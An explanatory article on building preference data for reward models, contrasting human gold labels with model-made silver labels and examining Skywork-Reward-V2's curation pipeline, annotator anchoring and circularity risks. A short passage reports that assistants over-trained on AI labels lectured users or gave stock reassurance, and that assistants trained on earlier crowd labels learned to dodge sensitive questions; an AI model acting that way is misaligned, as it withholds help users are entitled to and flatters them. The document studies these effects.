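# Building preference data with people and language models: gold labels, silver labels and the risk of circularity

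## Preference data and the difference between gold and silver labels

Preference data are records of which of two answers to the same request is better. Developers of chat models use them to train for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tone, helpfulness, and when to refuse. Paid human annotators made most of these judgments at first, but people are slow and expensive, so many developers now have language models make most of them and keep human effort for a small, carefully made part. Labels that rest on a human judgment are called gold, and labels made by models are called silver. The open question is how far a small gold set can keep a much larger silver set accurate, since the labelling models may share the faults of the models they help to train.

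### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes in detail how Meta collected preferences for its Llama 2 chat model. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from two variants of the model, and picked one. The annotator then marked the pick as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure".

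A reward model learns to score answers from many such pairs. It is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. That number is the model's score for a given prompt and answer. Training adjusts the model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how preference data are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect preferences between pairs of answers and train a reward model on them. Finally the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on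 the same pairs. In early 2023, RLHF was most of what people meant by training a model after its initial training on internet text. It now shares that stage with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, and preference data matter most for tasks without such a check.

The reward score is only a proxy for what people want, and it becomes less reliable as the language model changes. As Llama 2 improved, its answers became less like those its reward model was trained on, so Meta collected new comparisons of the latest version's answers before each round of tuning. Labelling is therefore a recurring cost, which is a large part of the appeal of automating it.

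### The Bradley-Terry model

Scores turn into predictions about people through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, of the difference between the scores. If the first answer scores 2.0 and the second scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same 73% because only the difference enters the formula, so a reward score has meaning only in comparison with another score.

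Training works backwards from the labels to the scores. The developer adjusts the model to minimise, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the annotator chose the answer with score 2.0, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and training moves the two scores a little further apart. If the annotator chose the other answer, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction nearly three times as hard. Suppose 100 people label this pair and 73 of them choose the first answer. The corrections then cancel out when the scores differ by about 1.0, so a model can learn a probability from many yes-or-no labels. Touvron and colleagues also subtracted a margin from the difference in scores. The margin was larger where the annotator had marked the chosen answer as significantly better, so the scores in clear cases ended up further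 apart.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what the formula assumes about annotators. Each answer has a fixed value, to which each annotator adds a personal bias before picking the answer with the higher total. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. An annotator picks A whenever their biases favour B by less than r(A) − r(B), and the share of annotators who do so is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. On this reading, the 73% for a gap of 1.0 is the share of annotators who pick A, not a measure of any one annotator's hesitation. If the difference in biases followed a standard normal distribution instead, the share would be 84%. The usual reasons for preferring the logistic version are a better fit to data and easier mathematics.

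The assumption that each answer has one fixed value is harder to accept. If half of all annotators strongly prefer long answers and half strongly prefer short ones, a long and a short answer get equal scores, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

The data are also very sparse. Sun and colleagues count more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models in a public arena where people rank whole chatbots, so each model is compared thousands of times. In reward modelling, an answer is typically compared with only one other answer, once. The reward model therefore has to generalise from the text of similar answers. Sun and colleagues find this somewhat less worrying because picking the best of several answers requires only a correct ranking, not correct probabilities.

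### Why preference labels are noisy

A preference label records the opinion of one person from a population whose opinions differ. If 73% of people prefer answer A, on average 27 labels in 100 will favour B, and none of those 27 need be a mistake. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is very different from labelling whether a photograph contains a cat, which has a correct answer. Most preference pairs have no true label to check an annotator against.

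Many pairs are also near ties. Meta's safety reward model agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of the safety test pairs where they had marked one answer as significantly better, but on only 55.3% of those where they had marked one as negligibly better or were unsure. Random guessing would get 50%. Agreement for its helpfulness reward model fell from 80.7% to 54.7% between the same two categories of helpfulness pairs. People also agreed with one another more often when the answers were clearly different.

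In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked three students to judge the same 400 pairs as win, tie or loss. Any two students gave the same verdict between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the individual students 59.7% of the time and with their majority vote 68.6% of the time. Three students are a small sample, but the result explains why developers began to trust models with this job. On ordinary chat questions, a strong model in 2023 already agreed with a given annotator about as often as another annotator would.

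Carelessness also adds noise to labels. Liu and colleagues assume that with some probability an annotator is tired or hurried and labels at random, and that otherwise the label follows the population's preference. They cite noise rates above 20% in many datasets, though it is hard to see how such a figure could cleanly separate carelessness from honest disagreement.

For silver labels, the average error rate matters less than whether the errors all lean the same way. Random errors do relatively little harm. In the worked pair above, if a fifth of all labels came from coin flips, the share choosing the first answer would fall from 73% to 68% and the fitted difference from 1.0 to about 0.78, but the first answer would still rank higher. A consistent bias is more harmful because the reward model learns it more firmly as data is added. Cui and colleagues warn that language models may favour answers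 for their position in the prompt, their length or their style. If a model with a slight bias toward long answers labels half a million pairs, a reward model trained on those labels will have the same bias.

### Where the term "silver standard" comes from

The terms "gold" and "silver" are older than chat models. Researchers in biomedical text mining write programs, called taggers, that find the names of genes, diseases, chemicals and species in scientific abstracts. They test the taggers on a gold standard, a set of abstracts that experts have marked up by hand. Such sets contained at most a few thousand documents.

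Around 2010 the CALBC project, a consortium of research groups and a software company, tried to do without the experts. Its first paper, *CALBC silver standard corpus* (2010), described combining the output of five automatic systems. A few months later, *The CALBC Silver Standard Corpus for Biomedical Named Entities* (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2010) proposed the silver standard as an approximation to gold and described the method on 150,000 abstracts. Automatic taggers from four partners marked up the same text. In a step the project called harmonisation, a program aligned their marks, counted near-identical stretches as matches, and kept any mark that at least two taggers agreed on.

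In *A Proposal for a Configurable Silver Standard* (2010), Hahn, Tomanek and colleagues, some of whom belonged to the project, acknowledged the trade-off between gold and silver labels. Gold sets are small, slow and expensive to make, but people trust them because experts made them. Silver sets are huge and can be made quickly and cheaply, but their validity "has yet to be determined experimentally". The group therefore had an expert biologist mark up 3,236 abstracts for genes and proteins, and used this small gold set only to choose the voting rule for the large silver one. The best setting for all the taggers together reached an F-score (a measure that balances missed names against false ones) of 76%, against 72% for the best single tagger.

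The same project ran into the typical danger of silver data, which is circularity. Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues invited outside teams to reproduce the silver corpus, as reported in *Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard* (2011). Two systems trained on the corpus matched it with average F-scores of 86% and 85%, while the four taggers whose votes had created it scored 67% to 76%. The trained systems had learned the consensus better than any of the taggers behind it, but that is not evidence that they found more real genes. When the organisers built a second corpus from the teams' submissions, they left out every system trained on the first, because errors in the first corpus could otherwise have come back as votes in the second.

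*Overview of DrugProt task at BioCreative VII*, a later account of a text-mining competition, describes the quality of the original corpus as unclear because there was no existing gold standard to test the taggers against. Hahn and colleagues had filled that gap only for genes and proteins.

### From human labels to AI labels

Chat developers' use of human labels and AI labels overlapped in time. In December 2022, before Llama 2, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic had trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. For each pair of answers, a program drew one of 16 written principles and asked a language model, as a multiple-choice question, which answer better satisfied it. The label was the probability the model gave each option, so a single AI label could record a 70–30 split, whereas a human pick records only a winner.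 This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. Anthropic mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both.

Human crowdworkers then compared the assistants and rated the one trained on AI labels less harmful than those trained on human labels. This comparison is useful evidence because the judges were not the labellers. Bai and colleagues also reported that too much training against this reward model led the assistant to lecture users, or to tell them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most of the hostile prompts. They also conceded that automated supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

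By July 2023, Meta had collected 1,418,091 comparisons from people, in weekly batches, and its reward model's accuracy was still rising with more data. Touvron and colleagues tried GPT-4 as an LLM judge, meaning a large language model prompted to choose the better of two answers. Its choice matched the annotators' on 58.6% of Meta's helpfulness pairs, compared with 63.2% for the reward model trained on Meta's data. The researchers also used GPT-4, alongside human raters, to compare finished chat models.

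Three months later, UltraFeedback used GPT-4 for all of its labels. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 scored all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a written reason for each score. These scores produced 340,025 preference pairs. A reward model trained only on these pairs predicted human choices correctly 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled test sets. Adding human-labelled data raised the average to 71.0%, but most of that gain came from test sets whose training portions were in the added data. On WebGPT, the only test set without this overlap, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 65.2%.

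### Who made the final judgment

In preference data, a gold label is one for which a human annotator made the final judgment, with or without tools. The annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models, had AI help, but their labels still count as gold. A silver label comes from a single LLM judge or several models voting, and is usually guided or checked using gold labels. Silver labels are also called pseudo-labels when the model that made them, or its successor, will train on them.

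"Gold" refers to who made the final judgment, and does not guarantee that the judgment is true or that it answers the question the developer had in mind. The gold standard that Hahn and colleagues used, for example, was the opinion of one biologist. When Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers compared answers for harm, they rewarded evasive replies, and the assistants trained on their labels learned to dodge sensitive questions. For later comparisons, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer the answer that engaged with the question when both were equally harmless. This changed what the gold labels measured, and the gap in harmlessness between two of the older kinds of assistant shrank.

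Human judgment still has an advantage over silver labels because it is independent of the models that produce and learn from the data. Circularity arises when a model's own judgments help decide the data used to train or test it, since its errors can then be counted as correct. UltraFeedback came close to this. GPT-4 labelled the pairs used to train a reward model, a chat model was trained against that reward model, and GPT-4 then compared the chat model's answers with those of rivals. Cui and colleagues also had people judge 266 of the same comparisons. The chat model's average win rate was similar under both, at 67.3% from GPT-4 and 64.3% from the human majority. On one benchmark, however, GPT-4 preferred the chat model in 61.0% of comparisons and people in only 46.3%. On another, GPT-4 preferred it in 57.1% and people in 68.1%. With at most a hundred pairs per benchmark, it is impossible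 to tell how much of these gaps is due to chance, but they could not have been found without the human labels.

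## How Skywork's annotators made human-verified labels with AI help

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of eight reward models released in July 2025 by Skywork AI, a laboratory of the Chinese company Kunlun. It is the best-documented attempt to use a small set of gold labels to guide a very large set of silver ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million for training. The team presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. The models are small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and are trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the team credits its results to the data.

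All 40 million pairs the team downloaded already had a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, and over 99% contained prompts or answers written by language models. Adding more of this data had stopped improving reward models. The team trained a separate reward model on each of nearly 40 popular public datasets and another on all of them together. The combined model averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks (public tests of reward models), slightly below the 69.4 of the best model trained on a single dataset. The team therefore set out to check and correct the labels it had.

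Skywork started with a seed of 80,000 pairs from its previous dataset and then worked in two stages. In the first, people and language models together went through somewhat fewer than a million pairs over eight rounds, including every pair that came from its source with a human label. In the second, models sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help.

The team used the gold labels from the first stage to choose the best version of its reward model, to give LLM judges examples to follow, and to train a separate reward model that helped filter the second stage. A recurring mistake in the gold labels could therefore spread to the rest of the data through any of these uses.

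### Five notes and a final judgment

Before an annotator judged a pair, a language model wrote five notes about it, which the team calls preference attributes. For a request to shorten a cover letter, one note might list brevity and a professional tone as desired attributes, and another might give the guideline to prefer the answer that keeps the applicant's main qualifications. Human annotators checked the quality of the notes in a random sample of 500 sets, marking the first three notes in each set as right or wrong and rating the other two from 1 to 5.

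| Attribute | What it records | Result of the human check |
|---|---|---|
| Task category | The kind of request, such as coding or creative writing | 96.2% right |
| Objectivity | Whether the choice is a matter of fact or of taste | 87.4% right |
| Controversiality | How much people are likely to disagree (low, medium or high) | 90.6% right |
| Desired attributes | Qualities that a user would want in a good answer | 4.52 out of 5 |
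| Annotation guideline | Criteria for choosing between these two answers | 4.03 out of 5 |

These are good results, but the checkers were approving or rejecting labels that a model had already proposed, and people are more likely to approve a plausible label than to choose it on their own. Objectivity, the weakest of the three yes-or-no notes, also had the most influence on the rest of the process.

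For gold pairs, annotators corrected the notes and then used them to choose the better answer. They could use search engines, general LLM assistants such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and models that specialise in mathematics or code. They had to use a search engine to check facts, and they had to instruct an LLM to run any code that needed checking. Liu, Zeng and colleagues count the result as human annotation because annotators could not leave the whole decision to an LLM and remained responsible for the final judgment.

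Two shortcuts made the work faster. The first applied to pairs that the notes classed as objective. The team sent the answers to an LLM in a large batch, each with its conversation, and the LLM marked each answer correct or incorrect. The annotator still read the answer "in general" but no longer had to consult an assistant about it. If the objectivity note was wrong, as it was in about one case in eight in the sample, the annotator could receive an answer to a question of taste that was already marked "correct".

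The other shortcut was to choose easier pairs. The team at first found many pairs with no clear winner, such as two answers that both responded to a vague request by asking for clarification in slightly different words. The team prioritized objective pairs with little controversy, and when an annotator could not decide, it discarded the pair instead of passing it to an LLM. This keeps near ties out of the gold set, but the set also under-represents questions on which people disagree, where human judgment is hardest to replace. About a quarter of the data the team classified was subjective, and a similar share had medium or high controversiality.

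For objective pairs, the human's contribution is not always clear. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found LLMs more efficient and more reliable than their annotators at mathematics and coding, because the annotators were not experts in every kind of problem. They say that among people, only a specialist could tell which answer was better in some pairs, and that an LLM with tools was the only practical alternative to hiring one. An annotator who cannot follow a proof can still confirm that the model addressed the right question and that its explanation is coherent. This check is useful but much weaker than an independent check of the proof, and both produce a gold label.

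### How much the notes and tools improved the labels

The team tested the protocol in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. The same annotators labelled a different subset of pairs in each of three conditions, because they might have remembered their earlier labels if the pairs had been repeated. The subsets had a similar mix of tasks, objectivity and controversiality. In one condition, annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. In another, they also saw the five notes. In the third, they followed the full protocol, with search engines and LLM assistants. The team used the labels from each condition to improve the same seed reward model, which had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

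Bare human labelling raised the score to 71.4, labelling with the notes raised it to 72.1, and the full protocol raised it to 74.2. Before the experiment, the team trained reward models on the three subsets to check that none was much better than the others, and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from bare labelling is smaller than that, so it may not be a real effect. The further 0.7 points from the notes is barely larger. Only the full protocol's additional 2.1 points is clearly too large to be explained by the choice of pairs.

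Unaided people improved the data very little, and one likely reason is that information requests and coding made up over 70% of the prompts. A person who can't use a search engine or run code will often misjudge answers to those. Several of the benchmarks also test whether a reward model prefers the factually or mathematically correct answer, so labels from annotators who checked the facts ought to help.

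Part of the gain may come from LLM assistants pulling annotators towards the choices LLMs would make. That would raise the reward model's scores on benchmarks whose labels come partly from LLMs, even if ordinary users liked its choices no better. Liu, Zeng and colleagues note that most preference benchmarks have labels from synthetic or automatic sources. In RMB, one of the seven they use, the pairs come from GPT-4 ratings that people then verified. An average over all seven benchmarks cannot separate this effect from a real improvement in the reward model. The experiment also covers only the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process with parts removed would have taken too long.

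### How many gold labels there were

Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the labelling, including some of the researchers, who worked unpaid. Each label took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Ten seconds is hardly enough to read two long answers, so annotators probably relied heavily on the notes and the automatic pre-checks for the quickest labels.

The team produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, or about 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the stated prices, these labels would have cost between $8,000 and $84,000.

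In their advice on budgeting, however, Liu, Zeng and colleagues write that "fewer than 500K pairs" went through full human verification. This is consistent with the figure of 100,000 but suggests far more labour. At 3,000 labels a week, half a million would have taken more than three years. They also put human effort at a couple of percent of the final training data, which fits 500,000 pairs out of 26 million, whereas 100,000 would be about 0.4%. The larger figure may be only a loose upper limit, or it may include pairs that annotators looked at and discarded. The lower range seems the better guide for anyone planning a similar project, and it agrees with the team's own recommendation of around 100,000 carefully selected gold pairs.

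### What a suggestion does to an annotator

Skywork's protocol rests on the idea that a person can take advice from a language model and still judge independently. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this idea directly, though on a different task, in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators recruited online marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

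One group of annotators worked without help. The other three saw themes picked by GPT-4, shown to one group as "suggested tags", to another as suggested tags "from AI", and to the third as highlighted options in the form. Each person worked in only one condition. The experiment involved 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations, including a partial repeat on conversations from Boston and another using Meta's Llama 3.1 in place of GPT-4.

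Without help, the human majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With GPT-4's suggestions, it chose 81% to 87%, depending on how they were displayed. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI still left agreement far above 40%. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

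The shift matters most when the labels serve as a test. GPT-4 had an average F-score of 0.47 when measured against the unaided majority and 0.79 when measured against people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way, although neither model had improved. The content of the data also changed. In the unaided labels, only four excerpts showed somebody basing a vaccination decision on data, which made it one of the rarest themes. The labels made with plain text suggestions had 19 such excerpts, and the theme tied for the second most common motive of its kind.

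Schroeder and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous task and hired crowdworkers without special training, so the effect on Skywork's annotators was probably smaller. Most of Skywork's pairs were objective, and when an LLM runs a program and the program crashes, annotators are right to follow its advice. Skywork's time saving is also more plausible than this experiment might suggest, because the batched pre-checks replaced separate conversations that annotators would otherwise have had with an assistant. The experiment is a closer comparison for subjective pairs, where the annotator had a model's description of a good answer and no program to run.

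Liu, Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence that their annotators did more than approve what the models proposed. They had the gold pairs labelled again in several ways. People without LLM tools agreed with the original gold label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, while LLMs working alone agreed on 75% and 63%. If the annotators had mostly copied their assistants, the LLMs would probably have matched the gold labels better than unaided people did, but they matched them less well, especially on subjective pairs. This does not rule out that the assistants had a smaller influence on the labels. The paper does not test for this by having two groups of annotators label the same subjective pairs, one with the notes and assistants and one without, and comparing how often each group agrees with the LLMs.

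Such a comparison would be valuable because Skywork used the same models throughout its pipeline. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 helped to write the notes, were available to annotators as assistants, and were later among the judges that made silver labels. If annotators absorbed a bias that these models share, the silver labels would look more accurate than they are when the team compared them with gold. This is a milder form of circularity than a model grading itself, and the team would find it hard to notice.

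### When annotators use AI without saying so

A ban on AI help, the obvious alternative, is difficult to enforce. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in June 2023 to summarise medical abstracts. The same task had been used before ChatGPT existed, so they trained a classifier to tell those older summaries from ones ChatGPT had written, then ran it on 46 new summaries. It classed 46% of them as synthetic at the usual threshold and 33% at a much stricter one. Keystroke records showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier counted all five as human. With so few summaries, the true share of synthetic ones could easily be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths.

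*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from two larger studies on another platform, Prolific. The first gave 168 workers no instructions about AI and estimated that about a third of their summaries came from LLMs. The second divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task. The estimate was 27.6% with no restrictions, and fell to 15.9% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use LLMs and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. A gentler request that workers use their own words made little difference. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used an LLM could not replace detection, because only 11 of the 31 whose work showed near-certain signs of it, such as text pasted from the ChatGPT website, admitted it.

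These figures date from 2023, and the tools and people's habits have changed since. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed LLM use in their data. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed it more often than those with one or two, so some of the other 56 probably missed it. Six of the 44 had kept the suspect answers in their data without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

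All three studies concern written text, and AI use is harder to detect in preference labels. Researchers usually spot a machine-written answer by its style or by how quickly it arrived, but a preference label is a single click, which has no style and may be quick even when the annotator is honest. Skywork had a small trained staff and openly permitted LLMs, so the team at least knew about the help. A developer who buys labels from an anonymous crowd and describes them as purely human may be getting more AI influence than Skywork did, with no record of it.

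AI help also undermines the usual ways of checking annotators. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves instead of comparing them with an expert. This exposes people who label at random, but a tired annotator can more easily accept whatever an LLM suggests, and would then look very consistent. Agreement between annotators also fails as a check, because carelessness then produces a shared bias instead of random noise. In the New York experiment, the share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five people accepted rose from 8% without help to 38% when the form highlighted them in advance.

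### Whose preferences the guideline leaves out

Even an annotator who follows the protocol perfectly judges each pair by a guideline that defines what counts as better, rather than by their own preference. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes labels more consistent, but that a fixed guideline "may not fully capture minority preferences". An annotator who likes blunt answers, for example, can't record that preference if warmth is the criterion for that pair.

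The team had a practical reason to accept the loss. In early experiments, reward models trained on pairs with opposing preferences tended to learn superficial features such as text formatting, probably because the opposing labels cancelled out. The researchers describe these findings as under-studied and left them out of their main results. They also noted that writing down the intended preference for each pair in advance could avoid the conflict, so a dataset could contain both preferences, each with its own guideline. They did not build the gold set that way, so where people disagree about what makes an answer good, the set mostly records the view that a language model wrote into the guideline and an annotator did not change.

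## How human-verified examples guided Skywork's LLM labels

In each of the eight rounds of the first stage, Skywork used its gold labels to find where the current reward model was making mistakes, which determined what to label next. The gold labels also served as worked examples for the LLM judges.

The judges only relabelled existing answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had first tried keeping only the prompts and generating new answers, but this did not scale within their budget. They also wanted a method that could handle messy public data, and they believed existing datasets still had unused value.

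Relabelling can correct a wrong label, but it can't help much when both answers are poor or nearly identical. The answers also come from the models the original dataset builders used, so they may differ from those of the policy a developer later trains. For that reason, Meta kept collecting new comparisons for Llama 2.

### One round, followed through a single pair

Suppose the gold set contains a request for a Python function that returns the last item of a list and handles an empty list. One answer has headings, a long explanation and a function that crashes when the list is empty. An annotator has marked the other answer, which is three lines long and works, as better.

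Suppose also that the pool of unchecked pairs contains a request for a function that averages a list of numbers and, again, must handle an empty list. The long answer divides by zero when the list is empty and the short one works, but the public dataset marks the long answer as "chosen". Both pairs are invented, but Skywork used the steps that follow.

The team starts the round by training a Bradley-Terry reward model on all the silver labels so far, then tests its checkpoints (versions saved during training) on the gold set. The checkpoint that matches the most gold labels becomes the "best reward model". For the last-item request, it might score the long answer 1.85 and the short answer 1.00. The annotator chose the short answer, but its score is 0.85 lower, so the model would give that choice a probability of only 0.30. Perhaps it learned from earlier silver labels that long, well-formatted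 answers usually win.

The next step is to search for unchecked pairs that resemble this mistake. An embedding model turns each conversation, together with the five notes about the pair, into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can find the closest matches quickly. The search returns eight pairs, including the averaging request, because it is also an objective coding task with a guideline about unusual inputs.

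To label the averaging pair, a second search finds similar pairs in the gold set, probably including the last-item pair. The judges' prompt starts with the human annotators' guideline, without its passages on using LLMs. It then gives up to eight gold pairs with their notes, followed by the averaging pair with its own notes. The prompt calls the two answers "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2" and presents them in random order.

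In one of the examples, a person preferred a short working function to a long broken one, and the LLM judges choose the short answer. Several models each vote more than once, and their combined vote becomes the silver label.

The averaging pair joins the silver set with its label reversed, and any pairs that people labelled during the round join the gold set. In the next round, the reward model trains on the corrected pair and many others. Suppose the probability it gives the annotator's choice in the last-item pair rises from 0.30 to 0.60. The model now ranks the two answers correctly but without much confidence, so the next search around that pair returns four new pairs instead of eight.

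After each round, the team also tested the reward model on a separate internal set of human labels. It used these scores only as a sanity check and went on to the next round regardless of the results.

### How many similar pairs to retrieve

The number of pairs to retrieve, k, depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled preference:

k = 8, if p is at most 0.5

k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p is above 0.5

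| p | Reward model's ranking | 8(1 − p) | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Wrong | Not used | 8 |
| 0.60 | Right, unsure | 3.2 | 4 |
| 0.70 | Right, fairly sure | 2.4 | 3 |
| 0.95 | Right, very sure | 0.4 | 1 |

The rule treats all wrong rankings alike, whether p is 0.49 or 0.01. k also drops from 8 at p = 0.50 to 4 at p = 0.51, and it can never be 5, 6 or 7.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe the search as starting from pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly, but their formula also gives a number of new pairs to find for each correct ranking, with one even when the model is confident. If the team applied the formula to the whole gold set, the search would focus on errors less than their description suggests. With 1,000 gold pairs, 750 of them ranked correctly, the 250 errors would bring in 2,000 new pairs and the correct rankings between 750 and 3,000, before removing duplicates. This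 may be a good thing, since a silver set made only of hard cases could distort what the reward model learns about ordinary ones.

The paper also doesn't make clear whether the formula applies to the second search. It gives the formula when describing the first search, for new pairs, but the judges' prompt is capped at eight examples, which is also the formula's maximum. The team may have given the judges a fixed number of examples, or more examples for pairs on which the reward model was unsure.

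Both searches compare conversations and notes but not the answers, so two coding requests can match closely even though one pair of answers differs by a bug and the other by the quality of the explanation. The notes reduce this problem because the annotation guideline describes how to choose between two particular answers. The team later concluded that it might have been better to have LLMs describe how the answers differed and use those descriptions to decide what to annotate first. By then, doing so for millions of pairs would have cost too much.

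### When the gold label is the mistake

The retrieval rule treats every disagreement between the reward model and a gold label as the reward model's mistake. Sometimes, though, the annotator is wrong or the two answers are almost equally good. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the search tends to collect near ties and circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent circular preferences however much data it is trained on.

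Wrong gold labels have a disproportionate influence. Suppose 50 labels in a gold set of 1,000 are wrong, and the reward model disagrees with all of them and also misranks 200 of the other 950 pairs. The wrong labels are then 5% of the gold set but 20% of the pairs that trigger a full search for eight neighbours. When the judges label those neighbours, the second search may well show them the same wrong label as an example.

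A single labelling mistake should do limited harm, because the prompt can hold seven other examples and the judges still compare the answers themselves. A mistake that annotators make repeatedly is more dangerous, because the other examples are likely to contain it too. For instance, if annotators tended to accept confident but wrong explanations of tax law, the prompt would contain several tax questions with the same error and little evidence that the labels were wrong.

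The gold set also becomes less independent as a test with each round. In the invented case, the last-item pair reveals an error, helps to label the averaging pair, and is then used to test whether training on the averaging pair has helped. Accuracy on the gold set will therefore probably rise faster than accuracy on fresh human labels. The internal validation set is a better guide, as long as none of its pairs are used as examples for the judges.

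### Other ways to give a judge human examples

Putting solved examples in a prompt is called few-shot prompting. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists written criteria for a good answer and example pairs with gold labels among the established ways to improve LLM judges. Skywork uses both, and its annotation guideline supplies the criteria. It also selects new examples for every pair, which matters because eight fixed examples could not cover prompts that range from cover letters to Python.

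*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a paper on training LLM agents to handle private information, uses human judgments more directly. People compare two reference answers to each training prompt, mark whether each answer leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs, and explain their choice in their own words. When the model in training writes new answers to that prompt, an LLM judge that can see the human annotations compares the new answers.

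That judge receives human judgments about the prompt it is working on, while Skywork's judges receive human judgments about similar prompts. A single gold label can therefore help with many pairs, but the judges must work out whether the reason behind it still applies. Skywork's examples include notes that annotators have corrected, but no explanation written by the annotator. A judge could take the last-item example to mean that working code matters most or that short answers are better, and only the notes and the other examples can help it tell which.

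*PrivacyAlign* also covers training a model on the annotations instead of having it read them each time. Skywork uses both approaches in sequence. Its judges read gold examples to make silver labels, and the reward model then learns from those labels, so it needs no examples when it is used.

The two projects also deal differently with position bias, the tendency of some LLM judges to favour an answer because it comes first or second. In the privacy project, the judge scores every pair in both orders and a program averages the results. Skywork randomises the order, which needs no extra calls to the judges. Position bias can still produce wrong labels, but at random instead of always in favour of the answer that the original dataset listed first.

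Skywork's judges also choose between two answers instead of giving each a score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues note that other researchers have had better results with separate scores, but they chose pairwise comparison because they could not hold human annotators and many different models to a common scale.

### How much one round improved the reward model

The team measured the effect of human guidance in an ablation of the first round. The ablation started from the same seed reward model as the experiment on annotators' tools. That model had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

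| Labels used in the round | Gain | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges, without human guidance | 0.1 over the seed | 71.1 |
| Human curation and LLM judges | 2.3 over the seed | 73.3 |
| The same, with similar gold pairs in the judges' prompt | A further 0.9 | 74.2 |

The resulting scores in the first two rows come from adding the gains to 71.0. The score in the last row matches the 74.2 that the team reported for its full annotation protocol.

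Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the gain from LLM judges alone was small enough that it could be random variation. Language models had already labelled much of the public data, so relabelling it with more of them may have replaced one set of errors with a similar set. The team also suggests that its judges may have been too weak. The nine models listed for the early rounds, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The team later replaced the weaker ones and added models that could search the web, but could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models at scale. Newer judges might well gain more than 0.1 points without human help.

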